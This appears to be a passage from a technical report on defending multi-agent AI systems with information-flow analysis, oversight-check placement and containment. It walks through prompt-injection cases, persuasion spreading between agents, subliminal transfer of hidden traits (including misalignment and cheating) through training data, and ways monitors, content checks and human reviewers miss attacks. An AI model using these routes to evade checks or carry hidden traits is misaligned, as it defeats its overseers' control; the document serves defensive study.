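A message that draws on both an outsider's request and a private record has the label (U, H). Under robust declassification, the system may not declassify such a message. FlowSeal cannot apply this rule because it has no integrity labels.

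Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES, and they say that a language model enforces its policies. In the design Costa and colleagues published, ordinary software enforces them. Its reader policy would block all three disguised requests if the private records were labelled correctly, but it would also block a harmless reply that had picked up a private record's label. FlowSeal's checker can let such a reply through, but relies on a model's judgement to do so.

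The company does not need that judgement for payment references, since an ordinary program can check that each one is a valid purchase-order number. If the company let the assistant answer suppliers' emails, no such simple check would cover the replies, so a model or an employee would have to decide which ones to release.

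## Where natural-language channels defeat the method

Agents mostly send one another prose, such as notes, tickets and summaries. Information-flow theory was developed for programs in which each value has a type and the code shows what happens to it. Prose has neither property, which causes problems for flow graphs, labels and gates.

### Useful text always interferes

Suppose the company wants its bookkeeping agent to read the assistant's notes, but also wants noninterference between the two agents. The bookkeeping agent would then have to make the same payments, with the same probabilities, whether it read real notes or blank pages, so the notes would be useless. Strict noninterference between agents that exchange free text therefore amounts to forbidding the exchange.

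With an ordinary program, an engineer might show that the code that picks the account number never reads the notes. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, explain why a language model doesn't allow this. At each position in the text, attention updates the model's internal state roughly like this:

new state = Σ (weight × trusted content) + Σ (weight × untrusted content)

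The result is a single list of numbers, from which the model computes both its words and its tool calls. The untrusted text enters that calculation unless every weight on it is zero. The text can therefore influence the output, though the influence may be small. Influence scores can suggest that one email made no difference to one answer, but they can't show how a differently worded email would have affected it.

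In practice, hardly anyone asks for strict noninterference. Li and colleagues measure their defence, PACE, against it but do not claim to achieve it. The company wants the notes to affect payments, for instance by showing which invoice is due, and objects only if they affect the account number. It can have an ordinary program, rather than the model, copy the number from the supplier list. The account for any given supplier then stays the same whatever the notes contain.

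### A sentence has no fixed role

Suppose a supplier's email ends with "please use the account below from now on". The assistant summarising the email treats that sentence as data, but the bookkeeping agent deciding where to send money treats it as an instruction. The label is (U, L) in both cases, because it records where the text came from and not how it will affect the next reader.

Conventional computers had a similar flaw. Programs and data shared memory, so an attacker could submit data that the machine then ran as code. Operating systems can now prevent this by making a region of memory writable or executable, but not both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that agents have no equivalent, and that a ban on following instructions found in data would rule out useful work. For example, an agent learns to use an unfamiliar service by reading its documentation, which is largely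 instructions from outside.

*Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes a defence that annotates outside text as data. The only attacks that still succeeded were those where the developer had explicitly asked the model to use the data as instructions, such as by following the steps in a document. The steps then ran with the developer's authority. Sometimes the developer had also prohibited an output that the steps would produce, and the model handled the contradiction inconsistently, with results splitting four to two across six nearly identical versions of one such test.

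Pant and colleagues argue that training alone can never fully solve the problem. They propose semantic-faithful control, a weaker requirement than noninterference. It allows the meaning of untrusted text to affect refusals, tool permissions and memory writes, but expressing the same meaning in a different form must not change those decisions. Existing attacks violate this requirement, since adding a meaningless string to a harmful request can turn a refusal into compliance.

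Part of their proof concerns how well anyone could tell, from a model's internal state, whether the state came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally common, and Δ is the total variation distance between the states they produce, the best possible guess is wrong with probability

½ (1 − Δ).

The error is 1% when Δ is 0.98, and it reaches 0 only if the two kinds of text never produce the same state. Individual words clearly overlap, because "the" has the same embedding in an instruction and in an email. But the proof assumes, without deriving it, that the states that determine tool calls also overlap. The result is therefore weaker than the word "impossible" suggests, and it gives no failure rate for any real model.

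The most practical solution is to have something outside the model authorise tool calls, and the theorem doesn't apply in that case. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise suggests external policy engines that decide which content may authorise an action.

### Meaning survives rewording

A content check searches for recognisable content, such as a card number, a forbidden phrase or a registered secret. This works well when the secret has a fixed form. But someone can reword or translate a confidential fact, or spread it across several messages, and a reader can still recover it.

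PACE includes a check of this kind, which looks for protected values in a fixed set of encodings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover paraphrase, translation or splitting. Adding patterns would help only a little, because a fact can be expressed in unlimited ways. Looser matching would flag more innocent text. Checks that compare meanings can catch some paraphrases, but they also have limits. Cai and colleagues use one in their auditing tool, and they exclude text hidden in images and some concealed encodings from the attacks they consider.

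Splitting a secret across messages can defeat even a perfect judge of single messages, because each message may be harmless on its own. *SafeFlow* (2026) describes a similar problem with tasks, "semantic fragmentation", in which every subtask looks acceptable but the overall request is unsafe. Its software examines recorded events from the whole workflow before any irreversible action, which only works if the record is complete. If one part of a secret leaves through the company's ticket table and another through an email from a different system, a monitor that covers only one of them will miss the connection.

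Labels stay with a note, or any fragment of it, however someone rewords it, so they don't have this weakness. But they can't show whether the note reveals anything. A rule that flags every path from a web page to a report would catch the leaked patient note that Cai and colleagues describe, but it would also flag ordinary research.

### Persuasion as an edge

The company's graph leaves out the employee who maintains the supplier list. She reads the tickets that the assistant files. After receiving a convincing fraudulent email, the assistant files a ticket to update a supplier's bank details, and she makes the change. Nobody broke into anything, and she used only her own permissions. Adding her to the graph creates a path from the ticket table through her to the supplier list, so the inbox can now reach every other component. A program that compares payments with the supplier list would approve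 payments to the false account, because it is now on the list.

An AI agent can play the same role as the employee. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models a large fleet of agents with two layers of connections. On the technical layer, a compromised agent takes over others through shared credentials or tools. On the semantic layer, it sends messages that make a harmful request look authorised, and the recipients carry out the request using their own permissions.

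Each compromised agent has c technical neighbours on average and compromises each with probability q. It can also send messages to c′ agents on average, and each accepts the request with probability p. The average number of new cases per case is therefore

R = cq + c′p.

If R is at most 1, outbreaks stay small. If R is greater than 1, a large outbreak becomes possible, and the share of the fleet it reaches, S, satisfies

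S = 1 − e^(−RS).

Suppose technical spread causes 0.6 new cases per case and persuasion causes 0.5:

| Active layers | New cases per case | Result of one starting case |
|---|---|---|
| Technical only | 0.6 | Dies out after an average of 2.5 cases in total |
| Persuasion only | 0.5 | Dies out after an average of 2 cases in total |
| Both | 1.1 | About an 18% chance of an outbreak that reaches about 18% of the fleet |

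The two layers together can sustain an outbreak that neither could sustain alone. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, rates of 0.8 and 0.4 add up to 1.2, and the outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet. An operator who tested only the technical layer would have judged the fleet safe.

The rates add only if a persuaded agent can spread the problem in both ways. If it can only pass on the message, a large outbreak requires one of the two rates to exceed 1 by itself. An outbreak with rates of 0.6 and 0.5 would then average five cases before dying out. Nagaraj and Lee think the rates usually add in a shared workspace, where the harmful action is often writing something that other agents will read.

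Their figures are illustrative, and they say that the real rates are hard to estimate because fleet-wide events are so rare. They cite one sign that persuasion could matter. In a 2025 trading experiment, Hansen and Lee reversed the colours that marked good and bad news but left the stated probabilities unchanged. About a quarter of the AI agents' decisions became outright errors.

Controls such as network segmentation and credential management are designed for the technical layer. If the persuasion rate alone exceeds 1, dividing the technical network into isolated blocks no longer limits how far an outbreak can spread. Nagaraj and Lee suggest showing agents where each message came from, preventing one agent's request from carrying the permissions of the person it works for, and limiting which agents can contact each other. In the example above, removing a fifth of the message links would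 lower the persuasion rate to 0.4 and the total to 1.0, low enough to prevent a large outbreak.

### Traits hidden in training data

Training creates another kind of edge. If the company fine-tuned the bookkeeping agent's model on the assistant's old notes, the assistant's model could influence the bookkeeping agent through patterns that nobody can see in the notes.

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, summarise the main experiment:

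1. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls.
2. The teacher generated data unrelated to owls, such as sequences of numbers.
3. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the preference.
4. They trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on what remained.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

Students trained on the numbers chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before. Broadly misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

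Gisler and colleagues found that ordinary prose can carry a preference too. Their teachers paraphrased sentences supplied by the researchers, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The increase was 18.1 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins. But the effect depended on the animal, and there was no significant increase for owls.

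**Shared ancestry.** Cloud and colleagues think the effect occurs because, when two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's output pushes its weights in a similar direction, whatever the output is about. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that shared ancestry makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. When the teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more than any control student did, with a median increase of 35.3 points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their original training data in different orders, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

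Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues observed it when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters, so whether it also occurs in large models trained this way remains unknown.

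Nief and colleagues also found that the effect usually fades if the student's standing instructions change after training. In one test, a student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when given the instructions it was trained with, and in 12.9% when given none.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the original result but found almost no effect in one model, Ministral 8B.

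Traits more complicated than a favourite animal can also spread this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. After learning from a teacher that cheated at chess, another student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. The teachers and students shared a base model, and the results were sensitive to the training set-up.

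The effect can last for many rounds of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained chains of ten models, each on numbers generated by the one before. The first teacher mentioned owls in every test answer, the next model in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The researchers had chosen two of their three chains because the first teachers produced plenty of usable data, so these rates may not be typical. When the researchers removed the default instructions, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal states still showed a shift towards the trait, which a test of behaviour alone could have missed.

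Reading the training data is unlikely to help. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from a neutral model's. It scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance, though a more powerful classifier might do better. Inspecting the trained model looks more promising. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) finds that comparing a model's internal activity before and after training can reveal the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues identified nearly every student's trait from its weights alone.

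### Which remedy addresses which failure

Four remedies cover different parts of the problem:

| Failure | Narrow typed channel | Quarantined model | Provenance | Accepting wide reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful text interferes | Limits how much | Protects the planning model only | Records it | Assumes it |
| Text has no fixed role | Leaves little room for instructions | Keeps outside instructions away from tools | Limits whose text can authorise an action | Assumes any text may act as an instruction |
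| Content checks miss meaning | Leaves less room to hide it | Little help, since a summary can carry it | Keeps the label after rewording | Assumes some will get through |
| Persuasion | Removes most of the room for a pretext | Helps if the reader cannot act | Shows who is really asking | Counts people and agents as routes |
| Traits in training data | No help | No help | Identifies the model that wrote the data | Counts the trained model as reachable |

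**Narrow typed channels.** The assistant could replace its note to the bookkeeping agent with a form containing a supplier chosen from a list, an invoice number, an amount and a due date. Shim and colleagues mention a similar defence, FAN, which converts incoming messages into a constrained protocol. The form can't carry a persuasive story, although the amount could still be false. It also can't carry "we agreed to pay half now and half on delivery", so a person would have to handle that invoice. Negotiations, complaints and explanations fit even less well.

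A narrow format doesn't stop subliminal learning, which first appeared in data that contained only numbers. When van der Weijden and colleagues reduced the numbers from three digits to one, the effect generally became stronger.

**Quarantined models.** A quarantined model can read a malicious email without being able to act on it. Zhou and Zhang describe multi-CaMeL, which applies the same idea between agents by sending trusted instructions and tool data through separate channels, so that the data stays out of the receiving planner's instructions. The protection weakens if the quarantined model's free-text answer goes back to a model that can call tools. Quarantine also works badly for tasks such as "follow the set-up guide on this page", because the agent has to take instructions from the page.

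*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) offers a compromise in which a model keeps its tools after reading untrusted data, but its privileges drop to those of the data's source. An agent that had read a supplier's email could do only what the supplier was allowed to do. It could not pay an invoice, though it could perhaps file a query about one.

Before each tool call, PACE traces where the arguments came from, rather than judging their content, and checks whether the user's authenticated request permits the call's effects. Text written by a model cannot extend that permission. Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three families of models. It had the lowest attack success rate outright in 62 of 79 comparisons, and its task performance was at most three points below that of an undefended agent. The permission check provided most of the security. None of 30 adaptive attacks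 achieved an effect outside the user's authority, though 30 attacks are too few to rule out a true success rate of up to about 10%. The tested version could also restore calls that the path check had blocked, so the proof that PACE cuts unsafe paths doesn't fully cover that version.

Provenance works less well when the authority has to come from the text itself. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a document says, the request gives the software little to check against. A signature would help establish the document's origin, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a genuine origin doesn't make the contents safe or correct.

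Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model generated the training data and testing that model for unwanted traits. Using a teacher from a different model family should also weaken the effect, but the company could then no longer train a model on its own output, which is often the cheapest source of data.

**Accepting wide reach.** The company can't make its suppliers' agents fill in forms. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that interactions between organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. The company could instead assume that an outsider may influence anything its assistant and bookkeeping agent write. Both agents could then keep using ordinary language, so tasks that need free text would not suffer. But the graph would no longer help distinguish safe notes from dangerous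 ones, and the company would have to rely on controlling the actions that follow from the notes.

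## Choosing which components to oversee and where to place checks

If an outsider may influence almost anything the company's agents write, the company has to decide which of the resulting actions to check. In the flow graph, a component needs oversight only if a source can reach it and it can reach a sink. A standard calculation finds the set of connections that requires the least checking while covering every route from a source to a sink.

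Assume the company has fixed the two problems it found in its graph. The assistant no longer saves attachments to the folder that payroll reads, and the employee who maintains the supplier list no longer takes new bank details from tickets. The graph again has its original ten components.

### Finding the region that needs oversight

The procedure uses two searches:

1. List the sources and the sinks.
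2. Search forwards from the sources and mark everything they can reach.
3. Search backwards from the sinks and mark everything that can reach them.
4. Keep the components that both searches marked.

With the inbox as the source, and the payment tool and finance dashboard as sinks, the other seven components come out as follows:

| Component | Can the inbox reach it? | Does it lead to payments? | Does it lead to the dashboard? |
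|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bookkeeping agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ticket table | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nightly job | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supplier list | No | Yes | Yes |
| Payroll | No | No | Yes |

The first five need oversight. The supplier list and payroll do not need it because no email can change them, although an error in either could do harm. If managers never act on the dashboard, it is no longer a sink, and the ticket table and nightly job do not need oversight either. An outsider can still influence them, but that influence cannot cause harm.

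The result holds only for the chosen sources. If the company also distrusts whoever edits payroll, the region also includes payroll, because payroll feeds the dashboard.

### The cheapest cut

Five components in the region do not need five separate checks. The company only has to check a cut, a set of edges that every path from the inbox to a sink must cross. Several cuts would work, at very different costs:

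| What the company checks | Items per day | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Notes and tickets, as the assistant writes them | 600 | 10 hours |
| Notes, as the bookkeeping agent reads them, and dashboard figures | 65 | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| Payment requests and dashboard figures | 30 | 30 minutes |

No cut has a smaller total daily count than the last one, which totals 30. Suppose we send 25 units along the route to the payment tool and five along the route to the dashboard. No edge carries more units than its daily count, and every unit must cross the cut somewhere, so the counts of the edges in any cut must add up to at least 30. Ford and Fulkerson proved in 1956 that the total of the smallest cut always equals the largest possible flow, and software finds minimum cuts by computing that flow. If the dashboard is harmless, the smallest cut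 consists of only the 25 payment requests.

Daily counts are a rough measure of review effort. If a payment took four minutes to review and everything else took one, the last cut would take 105 minutes and the one before it 65. But the 65-minute cut checks notes before the bookkeeping agent reads them, so it would miss any harm that starts with that agent's own model. A company that distrusts the model has to treat the agent as a source, which forces the cut back to the payment requests. If nobody can inspect an edge, the operator gives it an infinite weight so that the calculation never chooses it.

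Security researchers used minimum cuts this way before AI agents existed. In *Automating Security Mediation Placement*, King, Jha and colleagues (2010) built a graph of a Java program in which each cut corresponds to a set of places where a programmer could add security checks. Their software handled programs of 20,000 lines in under 100 seconds and reduced the number of locations programmers had to consider by 90%. Its suggestions resembled those of expert programmers 80% of the time.

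*A Cut Principle for Information Flow* (Guttman and Rowe, 2015) proves that controlling a cut is enough, because if the channels in the cut disclose nothing about a source, nothing beyond the cut can disclose anything about it. The same holds for partial disclosure. If a voting system lets only the final result cross the cut, nobody on the far side can learn more than the result. The limit still applies when parts of the system beyond the cut change, provided the cut behaves as before, so the company could replace its payment provider without repeating the analysis. The proof assumes fixed channels. Its definition of disclosure covers only what an observer can rule out, so the proof does not limit how far an email could shift the probability of a payment.

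A check that leaves one path open gives much weaker protection than a diagram suggests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, notes that agents are designed to look for another way forward after a user refuses a request.

### What a late check cannot see

A check next to the sink has few items to review but shows little about what influenced them. A payment request, for example, contains the payee, account number and amount, but not the email that raised the amount from £400 to £4,000. A program can compare the account number with the supplier list, but judging the amount requires the invoice or purchase order. A dashboard figure gives even less information about its origin, since "212 open tickets" looks the same whether customers or a prankster caused them.

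*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the pending action looks proper. A user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the file to the raw rows and to the user's restriction.

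A late check therefore needs a record of where the item came from, such as the provenance tags that some systems store with an agent's notes. Reading that record takes time. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with a bare prompt and 39 seconds with a full log of earlier steps. Reviewing the company's 25 daily payments at 39 seconds each would still take only about 16 minutes.

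Ordinary software can handle many items before a person sees them. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of workflows built on the automation platform n8n, describes one that resembles the company's bookkeeping. A language model extracts the vendor and the amount due from an invoice. Conventional code then checks for duplicates and matches the invoice against a database, and the workflow asks a person on Slack about ambiguous cases. Most of the workflows in the study, however, connect a model's output to outside actions without an explicit human step. The study also notes that a good design has to settle what happens when nobody replies; for payments, the safe default is to refuse.

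### Testing the placement

Once the company has chosen its checks, it can test them by deleting them from the graph and searching again from the inbox. If the search still reaches a sink, some path avoids every check.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automates this test for agent workflows. The software extracts a graph from a program written in one of four popular frameworks and labels each step by type, such as model, tool, router or human review. It then removes the human steps, runs a breadth-first search from the start, and reports any sensitive tool the search still reaches. It can check a graph of 5,000 steps in about a tenth of a second.

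Suppose the company adds a reviewer between the bookkeeping agent and the payment tool. If we delete the reviewer from the graph, the search from the inbox no longer reaches the payment tool, but it still reaches the dashboard through the nightly job. A second reviewer on the dashboard figures blocks that route. If the assistant were still saving attachments to the shared folder, the test would fail again because the search would find a path through the folder and payroll. The search can find such a path only if someone has included those edges in the graph.

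Agentproof's graph shows which step can follow which, rather than where data goes. Passing the test means that a human step comes before every sensitive tool, but the person may have reviewed something else. In LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, the software recognises human steps by looking for "human" in their names. A real review step called "manager approval" would therefore cause a false alarm. More dangerously, the software could count a step called "humanize reply" as a human review and miss an unchecked path.

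The tool can also check rules about order, but their wording matters. One example rule requires an approval to follow each deployment. A workflow that deployed first and asked for approval afterwards would satisfy this rule, but the deletion test would catch the missing review.

Xavier and colleagues ran Agentproof on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves. Ten had no human step, though the researchers considered some of these too low-risk to need one. Because they deliberately included known faults, the figure doesn't measure how common the problem is in practice.

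### Cutting after an alert

An operator can plan a cut in advance, but sometimes a fault has already spread before anyone notices. AIRLOCK, the containment software by Zhan and colleagues, computes a new cut while the agents are still running:

1. It traces forwards from the faulty item and marks every active run and pending action that depends on it.
2. It draws a graph of those runs and the actions their permissions would let them take next.
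3. It lists the available switches, such as pausing a task, holding its output or revoking a permission. Each has a cost, which estimates how much healthy work it would stop.
4. It picks the cheapest set of switches that separates the tainted runs from every protected action.

A switch counts only if it will take effect in time. If an action could happen at time d and a control command takes L to arrive, AIRLOCK requires

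current time + 50 milliseconds + L < d.

With the default L of 400 milliseconds, revoking a permission might not stop a lamp command due in 300 milliseconds. In tests with an artificial four-second delay, a version that ignored deadlines let a bad action through in one of 12 runs, and the full version let none through.

Finding the minimum-weight set of switches is NP-hard in general, because one switch, such as revoking a shared credential, can remove edges in several places. If each switch acts at a single point, and a stronger switch there removes every edge a weaker one does, a standard maximum-flow calculation solves the problem.

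Agents keep working while the switches take effect, so AIRLOCK can impose broader temporary holds first and release the unneeded ones after every machine has confirmed. Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted action reaches the protected sinks after this confirmation, assuming that every action passes through their software and that the alert identified the true source. In the main tests, confirmation took a median of 0.18 seconds.

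One test used the smart home with the corrupted device schedule, which taints the assistant but not the separate automation agent. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began taking requests. The table shows average counts per run after the alert:

| Response | Bad lamp commands | Tainted answers | Healthy automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
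| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| AIRLOCK, pausing everything tainted | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| AIRLOCK, minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Rejecting the schedule achieved nothing once the assistant had read it, but when the alert came before then, rejecting it prevented every bad command and kept all 45 answers correct. The best place to cut the information flow is near the source early on and near the sinks later.

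Blocking all device commands protected the lamps but also blocked commands from the healthy automation agent. Stopping the team protected the lamps by shutting down the assistant. The minimum cut revoked only the assistant's permission to control the lamp, so the assistant kept answering, but no response to the late alert produced any correct answers. Pausing everything tainted was arguably better here, since wrong answers may be worse than none.

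The minimum cut had a clearer advantage in an application that prepared real meeting rooms from a shared calendar. When one booking was corrupted at the root, pausing everything tainted left all six of the users' questions unanswered. The minimum cut let the assistant answer five of the six correctly and still stopped every wrong command. Stopping a team worked poorly when faults crossed team boundaries. In 54 runs of other multi-agent workflows, stopping a team prevented further harm in 15, while both versions of AIRLOCK prevented it in all 54.

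In these comparisons, every method received a correct alert, and the design does not cover agents that adapt to evade it. The design also depends on logs arriving quickly. When the researchers spread a workflow over 63 simulated sites, the central log fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and only one of 22 runs avoided harm after the alert. AIRLOCK correctly did not report the fault as contained in any of the 22 runs.

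### Checking permission as well as paths

A cut shows where to put a check but not what the check should decide. For example, genuine and fraudulent payments both travel from the inbox to the payment tool. Li and colleagues explain that a path shows only that an effect may occur, not whether the user asked for the call or an attacker induced it. Their theorem about inspecting components before installation shows that some of these decisions must wait until the agent acts, so their system, PACE, runs two checks just before each tool call.

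PACE's path check keeps a graph of where each argument came from. When an agent proposes a call, the check adds edges from the arguments to the call and from the call to its effect, then looks for a minimum cut between untrusted or protected data and an unsafe effect. Edges from past calls have infinite weight because those calls can't be undone. PACE can therefore either block the new call or neutralise every argument that the data can reach. Asking the user to confirm does not count as a cut, since it changes what the user sees without limiting what the call can do.

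The permission check works out the call's concrete effects and tests them against nine conditions. For example, the user's authenticated request must cover the effect, the recipient must be allowed to receive the data, and the cost must be within budget. If the company's instruction is to pay approved suppliers' invoices up to £5,000, a £900 payment to an approved supplier passes and a payment to a new account fails.

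The two checks give opposite results for the payments the company wants. The path check would block the £900 payment because a note based on a supplier's email may have influenced it, but the permission check would allow it because the request covers it. Li and colleagues describe two versions of PACE that resolve this conflict differently. The certified version never makes a call that would reopen a severed path, and it rechecks the final call if it has changed any arguments. The tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the permission check accepts it. It can also apply certain repairs without a final recheck, and it lets some reversible, low-impact calls through even if they fail a permission condition.

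An experiment with 1,167 cases and the model Qwen-3.8-27B shows how much this matters. PASB and AgentDyn are agent benchmarks, like AgentDojo:

| Checks in use | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | PASB attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 41.4% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0% | 31.0% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Permission check only | 0% | 0% | 64.6% | 36.7% |
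| Full tested version | 0% | 0% | 67.2% | 33.3% |

The path check alone made the agent nearly useless and still let many PASB attacks through. On AgentDyn, the path check found a path to cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls, and most tasks completed under the full version depended on restoring calls it had blocked. Li and colleagues got their good results with the full version and did not test the certified version, which has the stronger proof. These figures suggest that the certified version would block much legitimate work.

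The improvement varied across the full benchmarks. For AgentDojo's most effective type of attack, the success rate fell from 48–100%, depending on the model, to 0–8.1%. The weakest result was on a strengthened version of the InjecAgent benchmark, where 30.8% of attacks on an OpenAI model still succeeded, down from 50.5%. Task performance barely fell on the full benchmarks, but it halved on the AgentDyn cases in the smaller experiment.

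The company should therefore put the permission rule at the cut. Payment requests need checking because of this path, and the approved accounts and spending limits determine which requests go through.

### How much people can review

A list of 30 items a day helps only if somebody reads them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. Hyrax reports more direct evidence in a blog post about the change. Human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people think harder about one plan than about a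 stream of commands.

Poor approval prompts make the problem worse. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common kind in commercial products, a raw command on a single line, gives the reviewer the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105. Of those 105, 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, authorises whatever that script contains.

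Repeated approvals are also a poor reason to stop asking for approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than because they want the system to decide the same way in future.

RTBAS, the system by Zhong and colleagues that screens out irrelevant inputs, asks for confirmation only if the remaining labels violate a policy. In a test on 37 tasks involving private data, asking before every call produced needless confirmations in 29.7% of tasks, compared with 8.1% for RTBAS with a language model as the screener and 16.2% with the attention-based screener. In 10.8% of tasks, each version failed to ask when it should have. These misses don't necessarily leak data, because RTBAS hides data it considers irrelevant, but the agent may then lack information it needs. In the AgentDojo tests, RTBAS skipped the calls that needed confirmation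 instead of asking for it.

**Counting the interruptions.** *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* proposes two measures of how much an agent depends on people. Human-in-the-loop load is the total number of approvals needed across the tasks an agent completes. TCR@k is the share of all tasks it completes with at most k approvals each, so TCR@0 measures what it can do alone. With OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, the results were:

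| Agent | Total approvals | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia, which adds a policy-aware planner to FIDES, had a larger advantage with o4-mini. It required 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, although FIDES completed slightly more tasks overall (75.7% against 73.2%).

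Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse data before the agent reads it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement can replace ten later approvals. This moves the check from the actions to the data and makes that one decision more consequential, because a reviewer who missed a hidden instruction among the ten items would approve it along with the rest.

No people took part in these tests. The researchers assumed a person would approve every action in a successful task and stop any action that came from an attack. The counts measure how often an agent would interrupt someone, but not how well that person would decide.

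**Showing the consequence.** Hossain and colleagues tested people's decisions by assigning 80 volunteers to four approval screens, 20 to each. Every volunteer judged six harmless and six harmful requests. The first screen showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

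| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the effect of organising it is uncertain. After adjustment, the fourth screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the third, but the 95% credible interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. A late check most needs the history of earlier steps when a violation depends on a chain of several steps, and in those cases volunteers approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

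Half the requests in the study were harmful, but the company's reviewer might see one fraudulent payment a year, which makes it much harder to stay alert. Even under the study's favourable conditions, people using the best screen approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests.

The software that supplies the evidence for the fourth screen did better as an automatic gate. It traces where each file came from and compares the pending action with the user's instructions. In 120 attacked runs with each of two small models, it cut the runs in which harm occurred from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Completed harmless runs fell only from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106, respectively. This supports using software for every rule the company can state exactly and reserving human review for cases where the software lacks evidence.

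### Keeping overseers outside the agent's reach

A reviewer, monitor or log is another component, and the operator should add it to the graph. Nobody can put an overseer entirely out of reach, because the item under review carries the source's influence. The operator can protect the evidence the overseer compares it with, and the mechanism that carries out the decision. For the company's payment check, the graph gives these answers:

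| What the check uses | Can the inbox reach it? | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| The payment request | Yes | Treat it as the item under review |
| The supplier list | No, if nobody updates it from tickets | Read it directly |
| The agent's explanation of the payment | Yes | Leave it out, or mark it as the agent's own account |
| A log the agent can edit | Yes | Have the payment software write the log |
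| A language model's summary of the log | Yes, through text in the log | Never let it approve a payment alone |

The supplier list is no longer independent once a persuasive ticket can change it. Li and colleagues describe a similar failure when a reviewer judges an add-on by reading its specification. If the agent later follows that specification, the same attacker-written text is both what the reviewer must assess and the basis for approving it. Robust declassification applies the same idea by forbidding an attacker from influencing the decision to release a secret.

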